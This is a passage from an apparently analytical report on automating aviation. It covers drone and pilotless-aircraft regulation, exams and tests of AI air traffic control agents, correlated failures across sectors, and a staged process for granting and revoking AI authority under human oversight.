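| Zipline, company's list of approvals | Up to 100 | Regulator not named |

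The two FAA waivers are weaker precedents than their ratios suggest. Zipline's pilot has ground observers who watch the sky for at least two miles around each drone in flight, and operations must stop if satellite navigation fails. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing required the drones to pause at set points until someone had visually confirmed they were there. Both waivers also require that a fault in one drone not affect any other. That rule stops failures from spreading between drones, but a gust or radio outage could still hit every drone at once.

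The largest record comes from Zipline (2026), which reports more than 2.3 million deliveries over 130 million miles with no injuries. This record rules out, with 95% confidence, an injury rate above about 1.3 per million flights. That upper limit is still seven times the rate of fatal accidents on airline flights.

A drone can fail completely without hurting anyone. Zipline's original model weighs less than 55 pounds and has a parachute, according to an FAA environmental review (2026). If one flight in 10,000 ended with a parachute landing, Zipline would have had about 230 such failures, and its injury record could still be perfect. An airliner is about 3,000 times heavier, has no parachute and needs a runway. To learn anything about airliners from Zipline's record, a regulator would need to know how many flights ended somewhere other than planned, and why each one did.

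Zipline wants FAA approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, according to *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026). At that rate, it would repeat its entire record to date in 18 days. If each flight lasted 15 minutes and flights were spread evenly over 16 hours, about 2,000 drones would be in the air at any time. Supervising them would take 200 pilots at ten drones each, or 20 at 100 each, which explains why companies care so much about the number of drones per pilot.

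### The rules for drones and larger aircraft

In the United States, companies now need waivers or exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. The final version was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The proposal does not set a fixed number of drones per "flight coordinator", the person who watches the drones and intervenes if necessary. Instead, a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 active drones across its whole fleet, each weighing at most 55 pounds (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). Responsibility would move from an individual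 pilot to the company, and the FAA would not require coordinators or their supervisors to hold a pilot's certificate.

It is sensible for the rule not to set a number of drones per coordinator, since the right number depends on how often the aircraft need help. But the rule then relies on companies testing their coordinators properly. A company that tests them with one emergency at a time will overestimate how many drones they can manage. The test needs to include conditions, such as rising wind, in which every drone needs a decision at once.

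Little of Part 108 would carry over to airliners. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that the proposed rule covers low-altitude flights and does not allow drones to carry people. The proposal also makes avoiding traffic easier by changing who has to give way. Drones would yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some places a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone. The pilot of an old light aircraft may struggle to see a small drone in time to yield. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the rule in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

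ICAO's new standards for international remotely piloted flights by larger aircraft that fly among airliners apply from 26 November 2026. They cover the operator, the aircraft and the data link. They are written for aircraft with a remote pilot who can intervene, so they do not provide a route to approval for an aircraft that flies with no pilot.

In Europe, a pilotless aircraft that carries people needs full certification, as does the company that operates it. In a 2019 concept paper, EASA allowed for one control station to control several aircraft at once, including different types flown by different operators, but excluded fully autonomous flight from the planned rules.

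### Remote towers

Air traffic controllers can also work remotely. In 2015, Sweden began controlling the airport at Örnsköldsvik from a centre in another town, using cameras instead of tower windows. Several countries now run such centres. A controller usually serves one airport at a time, but European researchers have tested up to three at once.

The ratio problem is milder for towers than for remotely supervised aircraft because controllers can schedule much of their work, while an emergency such as an engine fire needs immediate attention. Suppose each of three airports needs the controller's full attention 10% of the time. If traffic arrived at random, two or more would need it at once 2.8% of the time. The controller can avoid most of these clashes by holding one departure for two minutes.

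If a remote tower's cameras or data link fail, the airport stops accepting traffic, and approaching crews hold or fly elsewhere. Remote towers are good evidence that people can do safety-critical work through cameras and a data link. They provide little evidence about whether aircraft can fly without pilots, because they rely on pilots to handle such failures.

### Avoiding traffic and choosing where to land

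An aircraft with no pilot on board or on the ground must routinely do everything in the lost-link procedure. Avoiding other traffic is easiest where airliners spend most of their time, because aircraft there carry transponders and controllers keep them apart. It is harder near small airports and below controlled airspace, where some aircraft broadcast nothing and have to be found by camera or radar.

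Speed makes this worse for airliners than for drones. Suppose a sensor detects an oncoming light aircraft one nautical mile away, flying at 120 knots. A drone flying at 60 knots would have 20 seconds before they met. An airliner descending at 250 knots would have less than 10, and it turns much more slowly. An airliner would therefore need sensors with a far longer range, and good results from drones wouldn't show that it had them. JARUS suggests adding a new set of flight rules for automated aircraft, alongside the visual and instrument rules, because the existing rules rely on a pilot looking out of the window.

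Software can choose a landing place well when there are several good runways. SAFELAND's automation would rank airports by runway length, weather and airline needs, and exclude those where the wind is too strong for an automatic landing. The choice is much harder when no runway is within reach, as when the crew of US Airways 1549 chose a river. To do the same, an automatic system would need to determine that the nearest runways were too far, rank water above streets, and detect the boats. Such cases are so rare that the system's designers would have to foresee them without examples to learn from.

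A drone's designers can avoid most of this problem by choosing routes away from people and letting the drone land, or come down under a parachute, almost anywhere along the way.

### Several failures at once

Engineers can write and test an automatic response to each failure they know of, but failures can also occur together. Thirty kinds of failure make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless or practically impossible, but somebody has to identify the ones that are dangerous and could happen.

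One event can also cause many failures. In 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst and damaged systems throughout the wing. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the resulting messages before landing safely in Singapore. They had to judge which messages to believe and whether a recommended action, such as moving fuel through a damaged wing, would make things worse. A ground supervisor with the same information could perhaps have made the same judgements, but would have needed about 50 minutes with no other aircraft to supervise and a link that had survived the damage.

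An automatic system might do better than people at some of this, because it can read every message at once and immediately calculate whether the aircraft can still stop on the runway. Its weakness would be handling damage that its designers never modelled.

### Aircraft that already fly without a pilot

The Chinese company EHang has gone furthest in carrying passengers without a pilot on board. Its EH216-S is an electric multicopter with two seats and no cockpit controls, supervised from a ground station. China's aviation authority certified the design in October 2023, and in March 2025 it approved two operators to carry paying passengers, beginning with short sightseeing trips.

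This shows that a regulator can approve passenger flights without a pilot on board. But the aircraft stays in the air for less than half an hour, flies low over planned routes and is never far from a place to land. An accident would also kill far fewer people than an airliner crash. If regulators accepted the same expected number of passenger deaths per flight, an airliner with 180 passengers would have to crash 90 times less often than a two-seater.

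Wisk wants to carry four passengers without a pilot on board, and has sought FAA certification for an aircraft designed to fly that way from the start. Its sixth-generation aircraft first flew in December 2025, when the FAA had not yet certified it. Regulators would learn more about airliners from Wisk's certification than from EHang's, because Wisk plans to fly instrument routes among conventional traffic, with each supervisor watching several aircraft. The certificate would still be for short flights in a small electric aircraft.

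Emergency landing systems have been in service for longer. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, takes over if the pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button. It chooses an airport based on runway, weather, terrain and fuel, announces over the radio what it is doing, lands and stops the engines. It was first used from start to finish in a real emergency in December 2025, when a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched itself on, and the two pilots, conscious and wearing oxygen masks, left it on. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

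That landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test. Statistically, one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a failure. The system can also be crude in some ways because it is a last resort. Controllers clear the airspace for it, and it only has to do better than an aircraft with nobody flying. An airliner that landed itself every day would have to wait its turn, accept a change of runway and abandon a landing when another aircraft was slow to leave the runway. If a link outage sent ten pilotless airliners to the same airport, controllers could not clear the airspace for each of them.

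The programme most relevant to airliners may be a freight one run by Reliable Robotics, a Californian company. It is fitting automation to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engined turboprop that many cargo airlines fly with one pilot. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan in 2023, and that November a Caravan flew with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised it from about 50 miles away. The FAA had not certified the system by the end of 2025, and the company plans to introduce it with a pilot still in the cockpit.

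A Caravan uses ordinary runways, flies under instrument rules and is handled by the same controllers as airliners. Like an airliner, it can't hover or stop, so it has to deal with lost links, bad weather and closed airports in much the same way. It carries no passengers, but it could still kill people on the ground or in another aircraft. A few hundred Caravans flying 1,000 hours a year each would soon show how often links fail, how long supervisors take to respond and how many aircraft need help in the same storm. They could not show that fatal accidents are as rare as on airliners, and a single-engined turboprop has far fewer systems that can fail together than an A380.

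## Testing an AI air traffic controller

A pilotless aircraft that flies among airliners still gets its instructions from a human controller. An AI doing that job would have to do more than keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In the most realistic exam so far, both AI systems kept all aircraft that far apart but still failed on safety.

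### One conflict, two solutions

Suppose aircraft A is cruising at 34,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 38,000 feet and has to descend to 30,000 feet before it leaves the sector, the block of airspace that one controller manages. Their paths cross, and they will be less than 5 nautical miles apart between three and five minutes from now.

The controller could clear B straight down to 30,000 feet. At 2,000 feet a minute, B reaches 33,000 feet, safely below A, 30 seconds before the two come within 5 miles. But if B's pilot starts down 40 seconds late, or B descends at only 1,600 feet a minute, the aircraft lose separation. To prevent that, the controller would have to notice the problem in time and reach a pilot by radio.

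The controller could instead clear B to 35,000 feet and give it the rest of the descent once it has passed A. If the radio fails after the first instruction, B levels off 1,000 feet above A and both fly on safely. Controllers call this ensuring separation, which means the aircraft stay apart even if nobody gives another instruction. This method takes two instructions instead of one, and B reaches 30,000 feet after seven and a half minutes instead of four. If the edge of the sector is only six minutes away, the controller may have to turn one of the aircraft.

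The direct descent will usually work, and when it does, a test that only counts losses of separation would give both solutions the same score. An instructor would still mark the direct descent as unsafe.

### An exam for trainees, adapted for machines

Carvell and colleagues adapted an exam for AI controllers, called Machine Basic Training, that grades this difference. New controllers at NATS start with a five-month course of classroom teaching and about 30 practice exercises in a simulator. The course covers a simplified version of the core of the job, and trainees need further training to get a licence. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team worked out which parts of the course an AI should have to master. They started from 39 objectives that the course measures in practical exercises, all of which trace back to UK regulation.

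An AI can practise on the 30 exercises as often as its developers like, but the team keeps the exam exercises hidden, as the college does with trainees. The exam has three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each one, grades every skill on a four-point scale and explains the grades in a report. A certified assessor then reads the reports and marks each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark, but a candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill. The assessor can overlook a small isolated error but not a pattern of them.

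Two prototypes from Project Bluebird, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training material and interviews with experts. Some of the rules resolve conflicts, and others shorten routes or get aircraft to their cruising level sooner. Falcon uses optimisation. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and altitudes, then repeatedly adjusts the plans to look for a set that is safe and efficient. A revised version of Hawk took the exam again in August 2025.

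| Skill | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (giving effective instructions) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (handing aircraft over as agreed) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessors' comments explain the safety grades. Falcon had no losses of separation, but in several situations it did not ensure that the aircraft would stay apart. Hawk also kept all aircraft separated, but the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. The college is strict about ensuring separation even with beginners, and a single safety error can severely lower a grade.

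Each agent did best at what its developers had specified. Falcon got full marks for coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Hawk got higher grades for controlling because it had learned its techniques from controllers, and instructors recognised them. Ensuring separation is harder to specify. It also conflicts with optimisation, because the shortest route that keeps aircraft 5 miles apart often leaves them exactly 5 miles apart, with no margin if a pilot reacts late.

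Hawk improved, but the improvement may not carry over fully to new traffic. In January, the assessor found three cases in which an aircraft missed its exit level, one of them by so much that it affected two other sectors. After the revision, every aircraft left at the right level. But Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the assessments probably used the same ones both times, and Hawk's developers had read the January reports before the second assessment.

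### How far the instructors agree

The grades also depend on which instructor gives them. To measure this, the team had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some controlled by AI agents and some by human trainees. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the runs identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. With seven instructors, W follows almost directly from the average correlation, so the two figures amount to a single piece of evidence.

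The instructors' grades agreed far more than random grades would. The instructors were as consistent when grading AI agents as when grading trainees, so the agents' unfamiliar style does not seem to have confused them. But with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors comparing the same two runs would agree on which was better roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed.

The average of seven instructors' grades would be much more reliable than a single grade, and the averages from two such panels would have a correlation of about 0.9. In the exam, one instructor grades each run. This may be enough for a trainee, whom other instructors will watch for months afterwards, but a regulator should ask for a panel to grade an AI that could end up running many sectors.

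### What an hour and a half can show

Three half-hour runs without a loss of separation show, with 95% confidence, only that the AI's average rate is no more than two losses per hour. If human controllers have one loss per 10,000 flight hours and a sector holds ten aircraft at a time, a controller would have one loss per 1,000 hours of work. An AI could be more than a thousand times worse and still have a fair chance of completing the three-run exam without a loss. Ruling out a rate worse than the human one, at the same confidence, would take 3,000 hours without a loss, or 6,000 runs.

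The exam also counts failures to ensure separation, which are much more common and so provide more information in 90 minutes. If Hawk's six failures were the only ones, its true rate was probably between 1.5 and 9 per hour. A short exam can therefore reject a poor controller, but it is much worse at confirming a good one. An AI that failed to ensure separation once every two hours on average would still have a 47% chance of completing all three runs without a failure.

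An AI could take a much longer exam than a person could. Ten computers, each simulating traffic at 20 times normal speed, would finish 3,000 hours of traffic in 15 hours. Software could count the losses of separation. After each instruction, it could also simulate the traffic with no further instructions to check whether any aircraft would get too close to each other. But instructors also judge whether a plan is orderly and makes sense, and nobody has a formula for that yet. Carvell and colleagues are trying to develop one by checking numerical measures against instructors' opinions.

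The college doesn't need 6,000 runs from a trainee, because a pass is stronger evidence of a person's wider ability than of an AI's. A trainee who solves three hard exercises can almost certainly see that a radar picture has frozen, understand a pilot who reports smoke in the cabin, and ask for help when confused. Examiners can take these abilities for granted, so they don't test them. Hawk has them only if somebody wrote a rule for them. Likewise, a trainee who can separate two aircraft at 34,000 feet can do it at 35,000, but testers would have to check this for a trained network.

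The adapted exam also covers less than the original. Besides radio communication and human factors, the team left out several tasks that involve other people or unusual aircraft:

- warning crews about nearby traffic
- checking the identity of aircraft that arrive from elsewhere
- settling a conflict with a neighbouring controller
- handling aircraft without a working transponder.

Trainees also take written and oral exams on subjects such as aviation law, which the AI version omits.

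Leaving out the radio also makes controlling the aircraft easier. The simulator allows an AI to send several instructions at once, but only one person can talk on a radio frequency at a time. A plan in which eight aircraft turn at the same moment would work in the exam, but over the radio the eighth aircraft would get its instruction more than a minute late if each instruction and readback took 10 seconds.

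In some ways, an AI is easier to assess than a person. A controller's performance varies with sleep and mood, and a trainee can't repeat an exercise a thousand times with small changes, such as one aircraft flying 20 knots faster. An exam for an AI should therefore run for thousands of hours, vary every exercise slightly, and include situations that an examiner would never bother to give a person, such as a frozen screen.

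### Agents and tests from 2026

Some newer agents learn by trial and error instead of following rules, but they have only managed much simpler traffic. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to guide two aircraft at the same altitude across an artificial sector. Controllers can give each aircraft nearly 200 different instructions, and learning to choose among so many is slow, so the network could only turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. A separate program then merged repeated turns, so that seven right turns became a single instruction to turn right 70 degrees.

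In 100 half-hour test runs, this agent had one loss of separation. A second agent, which could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, had nine. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but the test compared only two trained networks, and training them again might have given a different result. Even the better agent had a loss in 50 hours with just two aircraft. It also gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, which would be far too many for a radio frequency shared by a whole sector.

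The choice of penalty during training may matter more than these results. Some earlier agents lost points only when aircraft lost separation. Training with that penalty doesn't teach an agent to stop aircraft B at 35,000 feet if the direct descent keeps the aircraft separated in the simulator. The new agent also lost points for putting aircraft on paths predicted to bring them close together, even if it separated them later.

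Mallard, a newer rules-based agent, checks directly that separation is ensured. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with parallel lanes. Before committing to a plan, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and slow pilots, and also 15 minutes in which no aircraft gets further instructions. If one of the simulated pilots began descending 40 seconds late, Mallard would reject the direct descent for aircraft B.

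When Mallard finds a conflict, it tries a list of standard solutions in order, such as moving both aircraft to offset lanes or sending one lower. It simulates the whole sector again after each change, because solving one conflict can cause another. If the plan still isn't safe after three changes, it undoes the latest one and tries the next solution on the list. If it runs out of combinations, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a controller. Since every instruction comes from a known strategy, a controller can see why Mallard gave it.

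Controllers who reviewed Mallard's logic found it broadly familiar, but Mallard has been tested on only a few simple exercises from Machine Basic Training and has not taken the exam. The exam would also miss the effects of any errors in the digital twin, because Mallard checks its plans in the same twin that the exam would use.

Large language models are strong in radio communication, on which Hawk and Falcon were not tested. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as the controller for a recorded flight by a light aircraft around San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's 36 real transmissions one at a time and replied to them. A tenth model then selected the replies most similar to what the real controllers had said and graded them from 1 to 5.

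The nine models averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns correctly and 4.1 for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. The best one scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert who checked 180 of the replies was more generous, by nearly a point on correctness, but agreed that it was the weakest skill. (The expert could see the first set of grades, which may have influenced the second.)

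The models had no radar picture and no information about other traffic, so a human controller in the same position would also have had to guess. The test therefore shows little about how well a language model could control traffic with that data, and stronger models have been released since. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that further progress depends more on connecting models to live data than on improving prompts.

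Two of their findings would still matter if the models had radar data. First, the models' errors built up. Under the longest and strictest set of instructions, some models began answering "Roger" to everything and failed to hand the aircraft over to the next controller. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controllers' words, a model that had missed this handover got it right. An AI working a long shift would also be reading its own earlier mistakes. Second, the models sounded competent even when they were wrong, which gives pilots less reason to question a wrong instruction than if it were oddly worded.

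Extra training can improve language models at the control task itself. In the 2026 paper *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, language models steered small simulated drones, using a text description of each drone's situation at every step. The original model had many near mid-air collisions. Training it further for the task reduced them, both between drones it controlled and with drones that followed fixed rules. Because the tests used only small drones in a simulator, they don't show that the models are close to what airliners need.

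### What control centres use and plan

Carvell and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no control centre had a system that made controllers' decisions for them. The systems in use or under test differ in whether they warn, advise or instruct.

| System | Status | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFACTS and iTEC (UK) | In use | Predict aircraft paths and let controllers try out an instruction before giving it | Warn |
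| Aimee (Heathrow and Singapore) | In tests in 2025 | Watches the airfield by camera and points out possible conflicts | Warns |
| SMART (United States) | First use in September 2026 | Recommends changes to schedules and routes before departure | Advises |
| ARGOS (EUROCONTROL) | Prototype, not in operation in January 2026 | Works out solutions to conflicts | Would at least advise |
| Hawk, Falcon and Mallard | Simulation only | Control simulated traffic | Instruct |

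The largest programme is American. In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The contract covers two connected systems. One collects traffic and capacity data for the national command centre, and the other, SMART, uses the data to predict congestion and suggest how to avoid it. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) explains that SMART coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart, sometimes months ahead.

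SMART bases its recommendations on 200 streams of data, according to the FAA's launch announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. It started at three airports serving Washington on 21 September 2026. The Air Current reports that the FAA plans to have it fully in place by the end of 2028.

Controllers will still separate the aircraft, so a bad recommendation from SMART would mostly cause delays, but it could affect safety indirectly. The FAA wants the two systems to increase capacity as well as ease controllers' workload, and if airlines use all the added capacity, controllers could have more aircraft to handle when a forecast is wrong. Because SMART doesn't separate aircraft, even years of success with it would not be evidence that an AI can keep them apart.

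ARGOS is closer to the controller's job. Carvell and colleagues say it has come closer than any other system to automating decisions. It uses hand-written problem-solving methods rather than machine learning, so certifiers could trace its decisions to rules in the usual way. If EUROCONTROL puts ARGOS into service to advise controllers, their reasons for rejecting its suggestions would be useful evidence about whether it could ever instruct aircraft itself.

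Aimee works at airports instead of in en-route airspace. Searidge Technologies, which NATS owns, developed it to combine camera images with transcripts of what pilots say. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, Aimee can, for example, check that an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. For now, the controller decides how to respond to a warning, though Aimee might someday make such decisions itself. That would be a much larger step, because deciding whether the next aircraft should land or go around needs different evidence from spotting one on the runway.

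### One flaw in every sector

If a human controller misunderstands a procedure, the mistake usually affects one sector. An AI would probably run in many sectors at once, and every copy would have the same flaws. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the London centre simulated by Project Bluebird typically has 5 to 15 groups of sectors active, with one controller normally giving the instructions in each.

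Suppose 15 controllers each make a serious error on one day in 1,000, independently of one another. If an AI with the same error rate in each sector replaces them all, anything that triggers an error in one sector, such as a faulty wind forecast, triggers it in every sector.

| | 15 human controllers | One AI in 15 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 1,000 days, on average | 15 | 15 |
| Days with an error in at least one sector | 1 in 67 | 1 in 1,000 |
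| Days with errors in two or more sectors | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sectors affected on such a day | Nearly always 2 | 15 |

The AI makes the same total number of errors as the human controllers, but on far fewer days, because its errors affect all 15 sectors at once. Today, when one sector is in trouble, its neighbours can hold traffic back and a colleague can help, but nobody would have capacity to spare if all 15 were in trouble together. The AI and the human controllers would get the same score on an exam that tests one sector at a time.

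Real cases would fall between these extremes. Some triggers are local, such as an unusual route that exists in only one sector. People also share some errors, because they learn from the same manuals and work with the same equipment. On the day SMART launched, a circuit failed at an FAA facility in Philadelphia, and construction workers had cut the backup line. NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA had to pause flights at several airports, including Kennedy and LaGuardia in New York. Everybody could see that the line was dead, but a flawed AI would be harder to notice because it would keep sending instructions that looked normal.

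Copies of one AI could also fail to catch each other's errors at the boundary between sectors. A human controller who receives an aircraft at the wrong altitude will usually query the altitude. If two copies of an AI misread the same altitude restriction, one will send the aircraft at the wrong altitude and the other will accept it. Using different models in neighbouring sectors would help only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

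Sharing one model also helps to expose its flaws sooner. A flaw that shows up once in 100,000 hours of controlling would appear about once in 11 years in a single sector running day and night, but after 14 months on average across ten such sectors. A correction would then reach all ten at once. Until then, every sector would be at risk, and a faulty update would spread just as quickly as a correction.

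A regulator therefore needs evidence about the sectors as a group as well as individually. Testers could run all 15 together in a simulator, feed them the same wrong wind forecast or corrupted flight plan, and count how many fail at the same time. Pepper and colleagues' digital twin lets AI agents control selected sectors while the surrounding traffic follows recorded or simulated behaviour, so it could support such a test.

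### What controllers, providers and developers say

The American controllers' union, NATCA, has neither endorsed nor opposed SMART. It told NPR that it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing the system, and so could not say how SMART would affect controllers. The union's lack of involvement is a weakness in the programme, because controllers would be the first to notice if the software's forecasts led to an overloaded sector. By contrast, Hawk's developers based its rules on interviews with experts, and Mallard's developers asked working controllers to review its logic.

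Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, expects SMART to be one more tool and is not worried about it going wrong, since people will still keep aircraft separated. He doubts it will solve the larger problem of staffing. The FAA is short thousands of certified controllers, and many of those it has must work overtime. The shortage gives the FAA a reason to want more automation but also leaves fewer people to supervise it or take over from it.

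The US government says it has no plans to replace controllers. The transportation secretary says AI will enter the airspace gradually and stay under human oversight (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argues that small, early changes to schedules and routes can prevent congestion (OPB, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman from Virginia, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026).

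Air Space Intelligence describes its technology as commercially proven, and airlines such as Alaska already use its software to plan flights. That experience is relevant to planning routes, but it doesn't show whether the software can keep aircraft separated. The airlines' trade association supports SMART, which could save its members money.

Andy Taylor, chief solutions officer at NATS, told Scientific American that an AI can learn to look for exactly the same things as a controller. The NATS staff who worked on Machine Basic Training are more cautious about automating decisions, which they and their colleagues wrote "still seems distant". Their view deserves weight because they were reporting the failures of their own project's agents. Both views can be right, since watching a runway is a far narrower task than managing a sector.

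Some pilots object even to AI that only assists. John Leahy, a former chief pilot at British Airways, told Scientific American that automation can make things worse. Shem Malmquist, who flies the Boeing 777, warned that people who depend on automation become less vigilant, though he likes systems that take over routine messages. His concern applies most to the stage in which an AI gives the instructions and a controller monitors it. This has not been tested in any of the exams so far, because Hawk and Falcon worked alone and the instructors could watch but not intervene.

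## Granting authority in steps and taking it back

No control centre lets an AI instruct real aircraft, and no exam or simulator can fully show what would happen if one did. A regulator can find out only by giving the AI a little authority at a time and keeping the ability to take it back. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue for the same general approach in *HUCAN*, a paper from a European research project on certifying automated traffic control. They want approval to be a continuing process instead of a single event at the end of development.

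### Six gates

The table sets out one possible sequence of gates for an AI controller. No regulator has adopted it.

| Gate | What it can show | What it cannot show | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Data faults, crashes, wrong predictions, plainly unsafe instructions | What happens once aircraft follow the AI | An instruction that would have led to a loss of separation within minutes |
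| Advice | Which suggestions controllers reject, and why | How the AI performs when nobody filters its suggestions | Controllers accept bad suggestions that testers plant in simulator sessions |
| A person must approve each instruction | How the AI's plans turn out over many instructions | What the rejected instructions would have done | Too many dangerous instructions, including those that controllers stop |
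| A person can veto | Whether people notice errors in time | Whether the AI is safe with nobody watching | A veto that reaches the pilot too late |
| Sole control of quiet sectors | How the AI deals with its own mistakes | How it copes with busy traffic or rare emergencies | A serious error, or a takeover slower than planned |
| Wider use | Whether faults hit several sectors together | For many years, whether accidents are as rare as the limits require | The same fault in two sectors at once, or a failed drill for taking back control |

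The regulator should set the numbers in the last column before each gate opens, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to explain away a bad result. A bad result should send the AI back a gate until its developers have found the cause.

Approval is meaningful only if the controller has time to think about each instruction. If checking an instruction takes 10 seconds and the AI issues one every 20 seconds, checking takes half the controller's time. If traffic grows until the AI issues one every 10 seconds, the controller has to delay instructions or approve them unread.

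A veto saves time, but aircraft can move closer together before it takes effect. If a controller needs 30 seconds to notice a bad instruction and countermand it by radio, two aircraft closing at 900 knots will be 7.5 nautical miles closer by then. The AI therefore has to leave wider margins than the separation minimum at this gate.

The AI first works without a filter in quiet sectors, but evidence builds up slowly there. Three aircraft form 3 pairs that could collide, while 15 form 105, so an hour in a busy sector tests the AI on 35 times as many pairs as an hour in a quiet one. A good record in quiet sectors should therefore count only towards other quiet sectors.

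### What shadow operation leaves out

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and proposes instructions, but only the controller's instructions reach the pilots. Suppose two aircraft at the same level are converging. The AI proposes turning the first one 20 degrees right, but the controller tells the second one to descend, and they pass safely. The log then shows the AI's proposed turn beside a good outcome that the turn did not cause. The turn might have put the first aircraft in front of a third one four minutes later, but nobody can tell from the log because no aircraft flew the turn.

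The problem gets worse with each instruction. If the AI and the controller agree 80% of the time, real traffic follows the AI's plan through ten instructions in a row only 11% of the time. In the other cases, the AI is planning for traffic that a person has just sorted out, so it never has to correct its own mistakes. In the San Francisco Bay test, one language model got a handover right only when it saw real controllers' replies in place of its own. Shadow operation gives an AI that kind of help continuously.

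Testers therefore have to simulate what the AI's instructions would have done, so the results are again subject to simulator errors, such as the average 32-second mismatch in Project Bluebird's descent times. These errors affect short simulations less than long ones, which makes shadow operation more useful for rejecting an AI than for approving one. If the AI's instructions would have put two aircraft 90 seconds from a collision, no plausible simulator error could explain the result, but a plan that looks safe for 20 simulated minutes is much weaker evidence.

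When the AI and the controller agree, testers can check the simulator against the real outcome. The two will agree most often on easy traffic, though, so the check is weakest for the situations that matter most.

### Counting what people catch

Once controllers approve or veto the AI's instructions, aircraft follow its plans, but the safety record reflects the controllers' work as well as the AI's. Suppose an AI gives one dangerous instruction in 10,000 and the controller stops 99% of the dangerous ones. One instruction in a million would be dangerous and still reach an aircraft. At a centre that issues 5,000 instructions a day, this would happen about every 200 days, so the AI might look ready to work alone after six uneventful months. Without the controller, it would send a dangerous instruction to an aircraft every two days.

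The decision at the next gate should therefore depend on how many dangerous instructions the AI produced, including those that someone stopped. To count them, the provider has to log every refusal, change and veto, then simulate what would have happened without the intervention. The simulations will distinguish interventions that prevented a loss of separation from those that reflected only a controller's preference, such as for turning aircraft left.

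The log will still lack the errors that the controller missed. Reviewers can estimate how many there are with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the controller stopped 40 dangerous instructions. Reviewers who go through the full log without seeing the controller's decisions find 30, including 24 that the controller stopped. That suggests the controller stops 80% of dangerous instructions, so there were about 50 in total. The controller and the reviewers found 46 between them, which leaves about four that nobody noticed. The true total will be higher if both tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

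Air traffic control already does some counting of this kind. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) covers the high-level airspace over the North Atlantic, where providers reported 661 events in 2025. A mismatch between the filed route and the route the controller had cleared contributed to 39% of them. In 90% of those cases, a controller stopped the aircraft from deviating. A count of actual deviations would leave out these roughly 230 saves.

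If controllers intervene less often, the AI may have improved, or the controllers may have stopped looking closely, as happens with drivers who supervise self-driving cars. Regular simulator sessions with planted errors can help show which has happened. When interventions halve, the AI has probably improved if controllers still catch 95% of the planted errors, but probably hasn't if they catch only half as many as before.

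### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

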